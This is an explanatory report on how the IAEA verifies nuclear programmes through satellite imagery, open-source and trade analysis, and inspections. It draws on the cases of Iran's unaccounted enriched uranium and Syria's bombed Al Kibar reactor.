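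Analysts identify objects using the cues listed in Truong (2005): shape, size, pattern, texture, shadow, tone and association, which means what an object stands next to. They can also calculate an object's height from its shadow. On flat ground, the height equals the shadow's length multiplied by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon, so a chimney that casts a 20-metre shadow with the sun at 30 degrees is about 11.5 metres high. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported that the agency's imagery analysts had backgrounds in the nuclear industry, which should help with association because someone who has worked in a fuel plant knows what ought to stand beside it.

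Change detection means comparing images of the same place taken on different dates. In this example, cars outside the workshop every weekday would cast doubt on the state's report. Weeds growing across the only road to the workshop would make the report seem more likely to be true. A single image without cars would prove little, because the workers might have been at lunch.

A second analyst should ideally read the images without knowing what the first concluded, since the analysis depends so much on one person's ability to recognise equipment. Lafitte and colleagues do not mention such a review. The Swedish plan would have made a second reading difficult, because it gave each of its four experts a different job.

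The analyst's report separates what the images show from what other information suggests. It goes into the state evaluation, the agency's continuing review of all its information about one state. Inspectors can use the report to decide where to request access. The Swedish plan also had inspectors check the analysts' interpretations on the ground, so that the analysts could learn from their mistakes.

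### A textile plant and a hotel

Pabian collects cases in which outside analysts misread commercial images. They suspected that a cotton textile plant in Syria housed centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium by raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. In Iran, they mistook a hotel's large cylindrical concrete foundation for the beginning of a reactor. A "mystery complex" in China turned out to be a group of ordinary commercial factories.

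Analysts can make these mistakes because buildings with different purposes can have the same shape. A centrifuge hall and a textile plant can both be long, low buildings with plenty of electricity and air conditioning, and a reactor and a round hotel both start as a ring of concrete. An analyst can therefore measure a building correctly and still be wrong about its purpose. Someone who spends the day looking for nuclear plants is also likely to think of the nuclear explanation first.

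A misidentified foundation is easier to correct than a misidentified textile plant. After a few months, a hotel will have rows of windows and a car park, while a reactor will need a supply of cooling water, heavy electrical connections and probably a fence. Waiting does not help with a textile plant that has been running for years, and sharper pictures of its roof may not help much either. A trade directory, an employee's photograph or a record of cotton deliveries could quickly identify it. An inspectorate with a right of entry can also send someone to look. The IAEA did this at Yongbyon in September 1992, and its officials became convinced that one suspected location was harmless.

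Such errors multiply when analysts search a whole country. Suppose it has 10,000 large industrial buildings, one of which hides centrifuges. An analyst who misreads only 1% of the ordinary buildings will raise about 100 false alarms and, at best, find the one real site. The agency could not demand access to a hundred innocent factories without losing its members' patience. If a tip narrows the search to ten buildings, the same analyst will probably raise no false alarms. A good imagery unit therefore makes tips more useful, but it still needs them, or a substitute such as trade records, to narrow the search.

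A government can also try to mislead analysts. Pabian quotes an article from a CIA journal that calls the Soviet nuclear programme an exceptionally hard target because of Soviet concealment and deception. Satellites found many of the programme's important sites, but the West had few reliable sources on the ground and missed important developments inside those sites. This happened even though the United States had far more money and better cameras than the IAEA is ever likely to have.

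### Iran without inspectors

The agency has long experience of monitoring a country from outside. Quevenco explains that its analysts use satellite images to follow North Korea's nuclear programme, which inspectors cannot visit, and to keep a detailed plan ready for their return. In November 2026 Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, told the Board that North Korea had finished the exterior of a new extension to its enrichment plant at Yongbyon by the end of October, according to *Tổng giám đốc IAEA nói gì về hoạt động làm giàu urani*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô. Analysts can readily date this kind of construction from satellite images, but it is much harder for them to determine where a stock of uranium has gone, which was the agency's main question in Iran.

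On 12 June 2025 Iran notified the agency of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States attacked three sites on 22 June, and by the end of the month the agency had withdrawn its inspectors. They later returned only to facilities that had not been bombed.

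The IAEA estimated that on 13 June Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms, and the agency estimated the other 8 from past operating records. A bomb needs uranium enriched to about 90%, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, and most of the work of reaching that level is already done at 60%. The uranium was stored as uranium hexafluoride, a dense compound that is solid at room temperature. The whole stock would take up roughly 130 litres, about as much as a bathtub holds, though it has to be divided among many containers for safety. North Korea's plutonium also took up little space, but producing it left bulky waste that inspectors could look for. If Iran moved its containers from one tunnel to another, satellite images might show only a vehicle.

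Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60% in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. The IAEA's analysts saw regular vehicle traffic around the entrance in commercial satellite images. On 6 February 2026 the agency wrote to Iran about the traffic and asked to inspect the tunnels and measure the material. Iran answered the same day that normal inspections were untenable after the attacks. In the agency's summary of the reply, Iran did not dispute the traffic. The agency could raise its concerns about Isfahan using images that anyone can buy, whereas North Korea had dismissed the pictures of Yongbyon as an enemy's fabrication.

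The analysts could not tell from the imagery whether the drivers were removing uranium, repairing the tunnels or blocking the entrance against another attack. They also saw activity at the bombed enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, but the agency told the Board that it could not confirm the nature or purpose of that activity without access.

Images worked better for assessing damage. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the agency stopped all inspections. On 3 March its analysts found damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz, nine days before the first Iranian notification of an attack there recorded in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). They also located a damaged structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr. Iran reported an attack on the heavy water plant at Khondab on 27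 March, and two days later the analysts saw severe damage there. In these cases the agency quickly tested a government's statement against its own evidence, because what it was looking for was large and above ground.

The agency would need a nearly continuous record of every tunnel entrance since June 2025 to show that no uranium had left. One image a day of a single entrance would take 365 images a year, about 13% of all those the agency acquired in 2025, and a truck could still come and go between images. Even a perfect record would not show what each truck carried, so the agency could not solve the problem by spending more on images.

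The new enrichment plant at Isfahan presents a different problem, because Iran had declared it but the agency did not know exactly where it was. Diplomats told Reuters they believed it was in the tunnels. If so, analysts may have seen the right hillside in many images without being able to recognise the plant. Iran might have told the agency earlier under a rule it accepted in 2003, which requires a state to send design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. But Iran stopped applying this rule in February 2021, and the older version requires the information only about 180 days before nuclear material arrives. With a plan and a location in advance, analysts could have watched the construction and known which entrance to study.

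The agency's report of 13 November 2026 still gave the plant's location, status and contents as unknown, according to Reuters. It also said the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. The Iranian news site Tabnak published a Persian version of the report in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026) and pointed out there that being unable to rule out diversion is different from proving it. This is a fair reading, though Iran could end the uncertainty by letting inspectors in. The Board had already referred the case to the Security Council in September because Iran had failed to provide information and access.

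Grossi said in June 2026 that there was a "widespread impression" that the stock remained where it had been before the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The images may be consistent with that impression, but an impression would not meet the agency's own standard of verifying highly enriched uranium about once a month. On 17 June 2026, the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that provided for a final agreement under which Iran could dilute the material on site while the agency supervised. President Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July, according to Tabnak.

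On 18 November Grossi told the Board that the agency had lost its continuity of knowledge about the stock for about 18 months, according to the Turkish news report *UAEA Genel Direktörü Grossi, İran nükleer programında müzakerelere dönüş çağrısı yaptı*. Continuity of knowledge is the unbroken record of measurements, seals and camera footage that links the material in a store today to what inspectors last weighed. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" the next day. Inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites. If they return and find less than 440.9 kilograms, they will at least have dated pictures of vehicles at the tunnel entrance, which they can ask Iran to explain.

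## The IAEA's open-source and trade analysts

A satellite image can show when a building went up, but a scientific paper or a customs record may give a better clue to what happens inside. The IAEA employs analysts to look for such material, and they can read what a state publishes without its permission. But they still depend on companies and governments, which hold much of the trade information the analysts most want and decide whether to share it. Governments also pay for some of the analysts.

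### From accounts to open sources

Until 1997 one division of the safeguards department mainly supported the department's computers and processed the nuclear material accounts that states submitted. Barletta, Zarimpas and Zarucki (2009) describe in *Open Source Information Acquisition, Analysis, and Integration in the IAEA Department* how this changed with the Additional Protocol, approved that year. With considerable help from Member State Support Programmes, the agency retrained some of the division's staff, hired people with other skills, bought software and built databases.

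Under the protocol, a state also declares fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material, its manufacture of certain equipment and its plans for future facilities, among other things. Inspectors cannot check these entries by measuring nuclear material, so the agency relies largely on what others have published. If a university group has published three papers on separating isotopes with lasers and the state has declared no such research, the analysts have reason to ask why.

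By 2009 the work followed a daily routine. Search procedures filtered thousands of items, and analysts reviewed the hundreds that remained. They put the most relevant items in an email newsletter and saved useful ones in the Open Source Information System (OSIS), a library that all safeguards staff can search. Its topics follow the stages of producing and using nuclear fuel. Gastelum, a junior analyst in Vienna from 2009 to 2011, writes in her CV that she covered more than 20 countries a year and helped produce a daily briefing for over 500 staff.

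The analysts also compiled more than 100 "state files" a year. A file might contain a country's mining statistics, its nuclear laws and its engineers' conference papers. In the state evaluation, the agency compares the file with inspection reports, samples and images. Barletta and colleagues warn that a matter that seems settled one year can become important later, so analysts have to store old assessments where their successors will find them.

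Much of the material is news. Khaled, Reed and colleagues (2014), in *Collection, Analysis, and Dissemination of Open Source News and Analysis for Safeguards*, list local media, company press releases, parliamentary records and commentary by researchers as sources. Analysts judge each item for accuracy, bias and relevance, and pass on that judgement with the item. They need to check whether reports are independent, because ten newspapers may have copied one report. A government can also give a story about its rival to a journalist instead of to the agency, which then receives the government's tip as open-source information.

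### Software that ranks and sorts

OSIS now collects material from the web continuously, and analysts review, tag and annotate it. But *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024) explains that their searches of scientific papers still depend on exact words. A search for "centrifuge" would miss a paper about "thin-walled rotating cylinders". The agency has tested software that predicts how relevant a new document is and sorts documents by stage of the fuel cycle. It also wanted software that recognises similar documents, which could help analysts notice a new line of research or find scientists in two countries working on the same problem.

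Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 19 No. 43* reports a talk by Regine Schuler, an IAEA analyst, about another tool, software that extracts authors and their institutions from technical papers and maps who works with whom. It can show which foreign institutes a country's nuclear scientists collaborate with. People then read the papers the software selects.

The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports progress in using machine learning to collect and process information. The agency wants software to collect more items automatically and an analyst to validate them. It claims that its new tools have made the work more efficient but does not quantify the gain. It does publish the number of satellite images it acquires, which rose from 556 in 2017 to 1,768 in 2023, according to Parada and colleagues. The department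 has also introduced a chatbot that runs offline on its own premises, which protects confidential data. The agency says the chatbot is used mainly for administrative support.

These tools create new ways to miss something. Software that learns from the documents analysts kept in the past may give a low rank to signs of a method nobody has used before. Parada and colleagues point out that language models can invent answers, and suggest having the model retrieve passages from the agency's own library so that an analyst can check the sources behind an answer. A state could also use AI to plant false documents or images, and retrieval would not help if these were already in the library.

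### What the Khan network changed

In December 2003 the world learned that Libya had a secret nuclear weapons programme. Libya had bought the technology from a network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, known as the father of Pakistan's bomb. According to Kerr's *New Details Emerge on Pakistani Networks*, Pakistan admitted in early 2004 that the network had also supplied Iran and North Korea. A presentation by Fitzpatrick puts the number of foreign companies and middlemen involved at 30 or more.

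Tarvainen (2009), who headed the IAEA's trade unit, writes in *Unfair Trade* that some governments had been following signs of undeclared activity in Libya for some time, while the agency had noticed only weak indications and had not understood whether they were important. He thought that safeguards had concentrated on one facility or one state at a time and had no specific tools for a network that spanned several states. In February 2004, RFE/RL (2004) quoted a statement that "our inspections in Iran and in Libya" had exposed the black market. Inspections did reveal a good deal about it, but inspectors reached Libya's hidden equipment only after the Libyan government had decided to give up the programme.

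The agency then tried to identify the suppliers. By February 2004 it had a growing list of Europeans who might have been involved and had questioned at least two former employees of a German company, according to Dawn's *UN probing Europe's nuke black marketeers*. In September it reported progress but said it needed more information from foreign intermediaries and from workshops that had stored sensitive components, according to VOA's *IAEA Probes Nuclear Black Market* (2004). The agency has no police force and could not compel businessmen to talk. Officials attributed the latest breakthrough to arrests and raids in South Africa, Germany and Switzerland.

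It depended even more on Pakistan, which questioned Khan itself. The foreign ministry said it had shared its information with the IAEA and several countries, but Mishra (2006) notes that neither the agency nor the United States had published the details, so outsiders could not judge how much Pakistan had left out.

In November 2004 the agency set up the Nuclear Trade and Technology Analysis Unit to bring together everything it knew about procurement networks, investigate the known ones and look for others. The unit also had to keep a lasting record, since a middleman who supplied one country might supply another years later.

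### Following a purchase

A trade analyst begins by choosing which goods to look for. Mead's *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst* describes the work of Malin Ardhammar, a senior analyst. She and her colleagues regularly monitor trade in uranium and reactor parts. They investigate other goods case by case, including lasers, carbon fibre and transducers that measure gas pressure. Customs offices record goods under standard international codes, so the analysts need tables that link each item to a code. A single code may cover carbon fibre for both centrifuges and bicycles.

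Analysts next match exports with imports. Suppose one state declares that it sold a second state 40 tonnes of very pure graphite, which some reactors use. Under the Additional Protocol, the agency can ask the buyer to confirm the import. The analyst can also look up both countries in public records such as Comtrade, the United Nations trade database, and compare whatever quantities, dates, names and addresses they give. If the buyer's customs office recorded 60 tonnes, somebody needs to explain the other 20. The explanation may be innocent. The two countries can record the same cargo in different years if it leaves in December and arrives in January, and a clerk can enter the wrong code.

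Official trade statistics are often free and cover the whole world, but they usually give national totals without naming buyers. Private companies sell records of individual shipments, although these may cover only one or a few countries. *World Trade Data*, a survey that the European Commission carried out under its support programme, catalogued both kinds of source for the agency. Neither kind shows failed purchases, because customs offices have nothing to record when a manufacturer suspects a customer and refuses to sell.

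For this reason the agency also seeks procurement enquiries, in which a would-be buyer asks a company for a price or a specification. It launched an outreach programme in 2006 and had contacted about 20 states by the end of 2007. Several began to pass on export refusals and enquiries that their companies had not fulfilled. One enquiry may mean little on its own. But if manufacturers in three countries each received a request for the same unusual vacuum pump, from three trading companies with the same telephone number, only an analyst with all three requests would see the pattern.

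The analyst then has to find out who is behind the trading companies. Company registers, shipment records and software that maps connections can link a middleman to other customers. *Trick of the Trade* (2020), a report by the Washington research organisation C4ADS, used millions of trade records that anyone can obtain to identify 46 entities at high risk of illicitly buying for Pakistan's nuclear programme, beyond the more than 100 that governments had already listed. For India, the researchers used public tenders, in which organisations advertise what they want to buy. They identified 222 companies that had contracts with nuclear facilities outside IAEA safeguards, 86 of which had worked for more than one such facility. A high risk does not prove that a company broke the law, but it gives an investigator somewhere to start. Middlemen also buy AI chips, so an inspectorate for AI would need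 people who can do this work.

Finally, the analyst compares the purchases with the declared programme. *The use of trade statistics to map States' nuclear related industrial capabilities* (Marinova, Francis and colleagues, 2018) explains that the agency examines what nuclear-related equipment a state can make or import. It does this for every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard kind. Pumps and valves that have an obvious use in a large uranium fuel plant may be harder to explain in a country that has declared only a small research reactor, though its chemical industry might buy the same parts. The analyst cannot tell from trade records what the parts are for, but the agency can ask the state for an explanation or, if the safeguards agreement allows it, send inspectors.

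The outreach programme has the same weakness as intelligence tips, because governments choose what to pass on, and in this case they may also want to protect their own exporters. To get more data, the agency proposed that the Board ask all member states to volunteer information on exports, refusals and enquiries, but the committee that considered the idea could not agree on any recommendation. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 45 members at the time coordinated their export controls, shared refusals internally, but in 2009 the IAEA did not receive them regularly. The agency also promises strict confidentiality to states that take part, which encourages them to help but may make it difficult to show the evidence to the Board or to the accused state.

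### Who does the work

The IAEA's vacancy notices show what kind of people it looks for. United Nations bodies grade professional staff from P1, the most junior, to P5. In an older notice, *Safeguards Information Analyst (Nuclear Trade) (P3)*, the agency asked for five years' experience in non-proliferation or nuclear research, including at least three recent years working on procurement, export controls or customs. Experience with Palantir, a commercial program that can map links between people and companies, was an advantage.

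The IAEA has also asked for five years' experience in an open-source analyst, along with knowledge of how states have sought nuclear weapons. It offered a base salary of $70,212 and a cost-of-living supplement of $39,249. For several associate posts, it asked for only two years' experience and treated nuclear knowledge as an advantage rather than a requirement. These paid $56,046 with a supplement of $29,144. The agency was readvertising both kinds of job, perhaps because it had not found enough suitable people the first time.

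All these posts required English. The notices listed Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, the agency's other official languages, only as advantages. They did not mention Persian or Korean, although Iran and North Korea have been two of the agency's hardest cases. Analysts can use translation software or find a colleague who speaks the language. According to Barletta and colleagues, analysts also draw on regional collection centres, which were set up with help from support programmes and gather local material for Vienna.

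The agency normally limits professional staff to seven years. A team of 21 analysts would therefore lose three a year on average, even if nobody left early. This turnover is a problem because an analyst may need years to learn which institutes in a country do sensitive work and which newspapers merely repeat the government. But the limit also helps independence, because it prevents any analyst, or any government with a friend in the post, from controlling a country's file for decades.

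Nationality matters too. According to the notices, the agency selects staff without unfair distinction by nationality, puts competence and integrity first, and encourages candidates from developing countries. But someone with three years' experience in nuclear export controls is more likely to come from a country that exports nuclear equipment. The agency has a programme to train young professionals from other countries. It has trained 191 people from 75 states since 1983, four or five a year. The eight trainees in 2024 came from countries including Jordan, Namibia and the Philippines. The programme prepares them to work on safeguards in their own countries, so it does little to change the mix of staff in Vienna.

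### Posts that governments pay for

All the agency's money comes from governments in some form. Member states pay assessed shares of the regular budget, which they cannot earmark for a particular analyst, but they can also make extra contributions for a specific purpose. In one year of the Covid pandemic, these extra contributions made up about a seventh of the safeguards department's funding.

Some of this help directly supports information analysis. The UK government's *UK Support Programme to IAEA Safeguards 2016-2021* reports contributions to more than 35 tasks in five years. Britain supplied open-source information from two regional collection centres and helped improve the analysis of trade data. *Tools for trade analysis and open source information monitoring for nonproliferation* describes software that the European Commission's programme has produced for both jobs. Support programmes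 also had more than 60 training tasks under way in 2025, many of which gave agency staff access to working nuclear facilities.

Governments also pay for some staff. The IAEA's *Associate Safeguards Information Analyst (Open Source)* (2019), a job description posted by Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, describes a P2 post funded from outside the regular budget, in a category for junior professional officers and cost-free experts whose governments cover their cost to the agency. The analyst would monitor the news daily, review trade data, help produce the newsletter and contribute to state evaluations. Fluent Arabic or Spanish was "highly desirable".

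A government can influence the agency without giving such an analyst orders. By choosing which posts to fund, it can affect whether the agency gains another Arabic speaker or another customs expert. An analyst on a short posting will also need a job afterwards, perhaps with the same government. Gastelum later joined Sandia, an American government laboratory. Feldman, her co-author on *The International Safeguards Working Group on Open Source and Geospatial Information*, worked at another, Lawrence Livermore, and had lectured on the experience of being an IAEA open-source analyst. Such careers are not improper, and the two women led a professional group that helps to develop methods the agency can use. But a government that the agency accused could cite these careers as evidence of bias, much as Iraq, with some justification, accused UNSCOM's inspectors of spying.

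Analysts in Vienna may find a regional collection centre's influence harder to notice. If the centre doesn't send them papers about an ally's laboratory, they may never know that the papers exist. They could check by occasionally searching the same country's journals themselves and comparing the results, if someone on staff can read them.

Supporters can reply that the agency could not otherwise obtain the skills. The UK government says it provides experts for specialised work for which the agency cannot create a permanent post. A project to build a document classifier might need a programmer for 18 months, and few good programmers would move to Vienna for so short a contract without an employer to return to. The reopened vacancies also suggest recruitment is difficult. Only states and their companies can provide access to a working enrichment plant for training.

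This is convincing for rare skills and short projects. It is less convincing for a junior analyst who reads the news every day, because the agency will always need someone to do that. Junior analysts are also inexpensive. In 2024 the agency launched TechTrack, a recruitment scheme, and it wants governments to fund up to 20 posts under it at P1 and P2. At the salary and supplement offered to associate analysts, 20 people would cost about $1.7 million a year before benefits, or roughly 1% of the regular safeguards budget in the pandemic year. The member states that offer junior analysts for free also approve that budget, so they helped create the gap those analysts fill.

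The agency has some protection. A junior officer holds an agency grade and reports to an agency manager, and agency rules forbid staff to take instructions from any other authority. Rival states can also check each other's contributions. When the agency wanted a standard model of an undeclared nuclear facility, to estimate how quickly a state could build a bomb in secret, it took advice from experts supplied by 13 states and the European Commission. The states included the United States and Russia, so neither could easily have slanted the model without the other noticing. But when a single analyst decides which articles go into a country's file, no rival checks the selection.

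TechTrack may offer a better arrangement, because it has drawn applicants of more than 100 nationalities. If the agency chooses the analysts and the donors only pay, a Jordanian could read Arabic newspapers in a post that Germany pays for. The donor would then have little influence over the analyst's later career, though it could still stop paying.

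## Syria's Al Kibar reactor: checking a tip, 2008–2026

On 6 September 2007 Israeli jets destroyed a large box-shaped building near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. The IAEA calls the site Dair Alzour in its reports, but most other writers call it Al Kibar. Syria had not declared the building. The following spring the agency received a tip that it had been a nuclear reactor, but by then Syria had buried the ruins. The agency took three years to conclude that the tip was very likely true, and its inspectors first saw the reactor's cooling system and fuel fifteen years after that.

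### A tip after the bombing

The IAEA reported to its Board on the case many times under the same title, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic*. According to the first report (2008), the tip arrived in April 2008, but the November 2009 report gives the month as May. April seems more likely, because the agency wrote to Syria on 2 May to ask for a visit.

The agency did not name the governments behind the tip, though Syria called it "the American allegation". Those governments said that North Korea had helped build a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor in the building, that the reactor had not started up and contained no nuclear material, and that three other locations in Syria were connected with it. In a reactor of this type, blocks of graphite slow the neutrons so that natural uranium can sustain a chain reaction without the difficult work of enrichment.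 Plutonium builds up in the fuel as the reactor runs. North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon is of the same type, and according to the tip the Syrian one was about the same size, 25 megawatts of heat.

Mohamed ElBaradei, who then headed the agency, complained in the first report that the bombing and the late tip had "severely hampered" its work. If the tip had arrived in the summer of 2007, the agency could have asked to enter an intact building. Syria might have refused, as North Korea did in 1993, but the Board could then have considered the refusal alongside the other evidence. A government planning a surprise attack has a reason not to tell an inspectorate about the target. Israel did not publicly acknowledge the attack until March 2018.

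### Seven weeks without a commercial picture

The agency's imagery analysts started with archived satellite images, which showed that construction had begun between 26 April and 4 August 2001 and continued until August 2007. The agency had opened its imagery unit in 2001, so its analysts could have bought pictures of the site during those six years, but they had no reason to choose this building over thousands of others.

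The earliest commercial images that the agency could obtain from after the bombing were taken on 24 October 2007, 48 days later. They showed that Syria had cleared and levelled the site on a large scale. Only images from governments covered the period in between. These showed Syrian workers recovering equipment from the ruin and covering parts of it, then demolishing the rest and burying it.

In his report, ElBaradei told the Board that the agency could not get high-resolution images from commercial vendors for the period just after the bombing, but he did not explain why. Perhaps no company had photographed the site in those weeks, since few commercial satellites had high-resolution cameras in 2007 and few people knew where to point them. Or a company may have had an image that it would not sell, or that its government would not let it sell. The agency's later reports do not settle the question,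 and there is no sound basis for calling the gap deliberate.

The IAEA's report of May 2011 mentions a satellite radar image of the ruin, taken shortly after the attack, which the agency had "procured". The word suggests a purchase, although the report names no seller. The image was consistent with the governments' pictures as far as its resolution allowed, so the agency had at least a partial check on them.

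Because of the gap, the agency also needed governments' permission to use its best evidence. In November 2008 it planned to show Syria the relevant images only "to the extent" that the providers had authorised it. By June 2009 it was offering to share all its satellite images, including those from member states, according to its report that month. Syria declined to look at them.

### One day at the site

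Syria agreed to a visit, and inspectors spent 23 June 2008 at Al Kibar. They could enter every building still standing and take environmental samples. Syria described this access as a transparency measure, meaning it was voluntary. It gave the inspectors no documents about the destroyed building, did not let them see the debris or the salvaged equipment, and kept them out of the three other locations. Satellite images showed that soon after the agency asked to visit those locations, somebody had landscaped the ground and removed large containers. The agency acknowledged that this activity might have had nothing to do with Al Kibar.

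The Syrians said the building had been a military installation connected with missiles. They argued that it could not have been a reactor because the area lacked reliable electricity and large quantities of treated water. The inspectors could test part of this argument because the bombing had left the pumps at the river intact.

In a reactor of this kind, gas carries heat away from the fuel and passes it to water. Syria said that the pumps supplied a civilian water treatment plant about 5 kilometres to the east. But satellite images showed that no pipe connected the pumps to the plant before the bombing. Pipes ran from the river to the building that was later destroyed, and another pipe ran from the building to a point downstream of the pumps, where it could return warm water without the pumps drawing it in again. After the bombing, Syria removed sections of the return pipe and laid a large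 new pipe to the treatment plant.

The inspectors also saw all the river pumps running. The agency calculated that the pumps could cool a reactor producing 25 megawatts of heat, far more than a missile building would need. Running them took a significant fraction of the electricity that such a reactor would require, which weakened Syria's claim about the power supply. These findings depended a good deal on the agency's own staff, who had seen the pumps in person and knew the Yongbyon reactor.

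### From a wipe to a particle

Industrial work with uranium releases tiny particles that settle on nearby surfaces and are very hard to clean up completely. To collect them, an inspector puts on fresh gloves, wipes a surface with a small piece of clean cloth, and seals the cloth in two bags, one inside the other, because dust from the inspector's last visit could ruin the result. Syria had demolished the main building at Al Kibar, so the inspectors had to sample what was left on the site.

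The laboratory first measures the whole sample to see whether it contains much radioactive material. Analysts then search for the few uranium particles among a vast number of ordinary dust particles. An electron microscope shows a particle's shape and which elements it contains. Analysts measure its isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses, using a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by mass. About 0.7% of the atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235, and enrichment raises this share. A lower share usually means that the sample contains depleted uranium, which is left over from enrichment.

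The uranium particles from Al Kibar had the natural mix of isotopes, but the agency called them "anthropogenic", meaning that somebody had processed the uranium chemically. They also did not match any nuclear material that Syria had declared.

Several laboratories in the agency's Network of Analytical Laboratories analyzed the Syrian samples. The network includes the agency's own laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and others that belong to member states and the European Commission. The reports do not name the laboratories involved or give Seibersdorf's share of the work, but the agency almost certainly relied on governments for part of the analysis.

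Dependence on outside laboratories is less serious than dependence on tips. The agency's own inspectors chose where to take swipe samples, and Syrian officials could watch them. An inspectorate can send parts of a sample to laboratories in different countries under code numbers that hide where it came from. A laboratory that wanted to help its government would have to guess which sample to falsify, and another laboratory could still contradict its result. But sending samples out gives more people access to the results. Syria complained in November 2008 that somebody had leaked the results to the media, and said it feared that other parties were using the agency's work for political purposes.

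The agency gave Syria the results on 22 October 2008, four months after the visit. Syria replied that the evidence was thin, because one sample had yielded three uranium particles while four others taken within 30 metres had yielded none. Three particles are not many, but the IAEA reported in February 2009 that further analysis had found more. Uneven results are also not surprising at a site that bulldozers have recently covered. The samples also contained graphite and stainless steel. The steel was suitable for a reactor but also for other uses, and the graphite particles were too small for the laboratories to tell whether the material had been pure enough for a reactor.

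### Could the uranium have come from missiles?

Syria said the uranium could only have come from the Israeli missiles. The claim was somewhat plausible, because some armies fire shells with cores of depleted uranium, a very dense metal that penetrates armour well. Syria asked the agency to find out what the missiles had contained.

By February 2009 the agency had compared the particles with what a uranium munition would be expected to leave behind, and their isotopes, chemical composition and shape did not match. The laboratories had found natural uranium, which contains more uranium-235 than the depleted uranium used in munitions. The agency concluded that there was a "low probability" that missiles were the source. In 2011 it reached the same conclusion from the particles' shape and distribution, and also thought it unlikely that they had drifted in through the air.

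The agency would have preferred to test the missiles themselves. It asked Syria for access to the debris and the remains of the munitions, which might have supported Syria's explanation. Syria answered that it had disposed of the debris and could not grant the request, according to the IAEA's February 2010 report. The agency also asked Israel what the munitions had contained, information that might have disproved Syria's explanation. Israel replied in December 2008 that it "could not have been the source" and gave no details. The agency asked again in May 2009 and had received no answer by November.

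Even if the missile explanation was wrong, the particles did not show that the building was a reactor. According to the tip, no nuclear material had entered the building, so nobody had predicted uranium dust there. The agency never established where the particles came from. They suggested that somebody had done nuclear work connected with the site, which Syria denied, but they did not show what kind of work it was.

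A smaller problem in Damascus, where Syria gave inspectors access, had a better outcome. In August 2008 inspectors took routine samples at a declared research reactor and found particles of processed uranium that Syria had not declared. Syria first blamed laboratory reference materials or a transport container. The agency sampled both in July 2009 and found no such particles. Syria then said that its scientists had made tens of grams of a uranium compound from yellowcake, a powder of concentrated uranium ore, produced at a plant in Homs. In April 2011 Syria let inspectors take samples at the Homs plant. The results did not contradict the new account, so the agency returned the matter to routine safeguards.

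### The evidence behind "very likely"

In May 2011 the agency told the Board that the destroyed building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. The main evidence came from the agency's own work, commercial purchases and other governments.

| Obtained by the IAEA | Bought commercially | Supplied by states |
|---|---|---|
| Particles of uranium, graphite and stainless steel from the visit of June 2008 | Images from 2001 to August 2007, showing the building's dimensions and the progress of construction | The allegation itself, including the reactor's type, size and North Korean origin |
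| Inspectors' observations of the pumps and electrical equipment | Images from 24 October 2007, showing the cleared site | Images from two states, taken soon after the bombing, showing the layout inside the building |
| Syria's answers to the agency's questions | A radar image taken soon after the bombing, if "procured" means bought | A photograph of the bombed building, and published photographs of a reactor vessel |
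| | | Images of Syria salvaging equipment and burying the ruins |

Some evidence is hard to place in the table. The report does not say who supplied the images of the pipework, or how the agency obtained shipping documents for barite, a mineral that makes concrete better at blocking radiation. Syria's atomic energy commission bought large quantities of barite between 2002 and 2006. Syria said it was for radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents gave its purpose as acid filtration. After the bombing, the commission stopped the remaining deliveries. The agency said only that it could not rule out a nuclear use.

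Governments supplied the most specific evidence. The pictures from the two states showed the agency's analysts a large central hall, a cylindrical shield, structures for heat exchangers and a pond for used fuel, all of which a reactor would need. The agency estimated from the published photographs and other information that the core had 843 fuel channels. The commercial images could show that the building was the right size, but not what was inside it.

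Some of this evidence is less independent than it looks. According to the report, a photograph from one member state corroborated the allegation that Syria had added walls and a roof to disguise the building, but the allegation also came from member states, perhaps including the same one. The radar image, the pipework and the uranium particles come closer to strict corroboration, and Syria never explained them convincingly.

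Without the governments' pictures, the agency would have had evidence only of an undeclared building of suspicious size, with a powerful cooling system and unexplained uranium dust. That would have justified a demand for access, but probably not a finding of "very likely". The Board would have had to choose between American pictures and Syrian denials if the agency had not done its own work. The agency said that absolute proof was impossible and that it had to draw "reasonable" inferences from all the available information.

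In June 2011, the Board voted for a resolution finding that Syria's "undeclared construction of a nuclear reactor" broke its safeguards agreement, according to the IAEA's report of September 2024. The Board thus treated as fact what the agency's staff had called very likely. It reported Syria to the UN Security Council, but the Syrian government still did not open the three other locations.

### The agency gets in

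Access improved while Bashar al-Assad was still president. In March 2024 Syria agreed to work with the agency on the unresolved questions, according to the IAEA's September 2025 report. Inspectors, who had first asked to visit the three locations in May 2008, took samples at two of them in late June and at the third in October.

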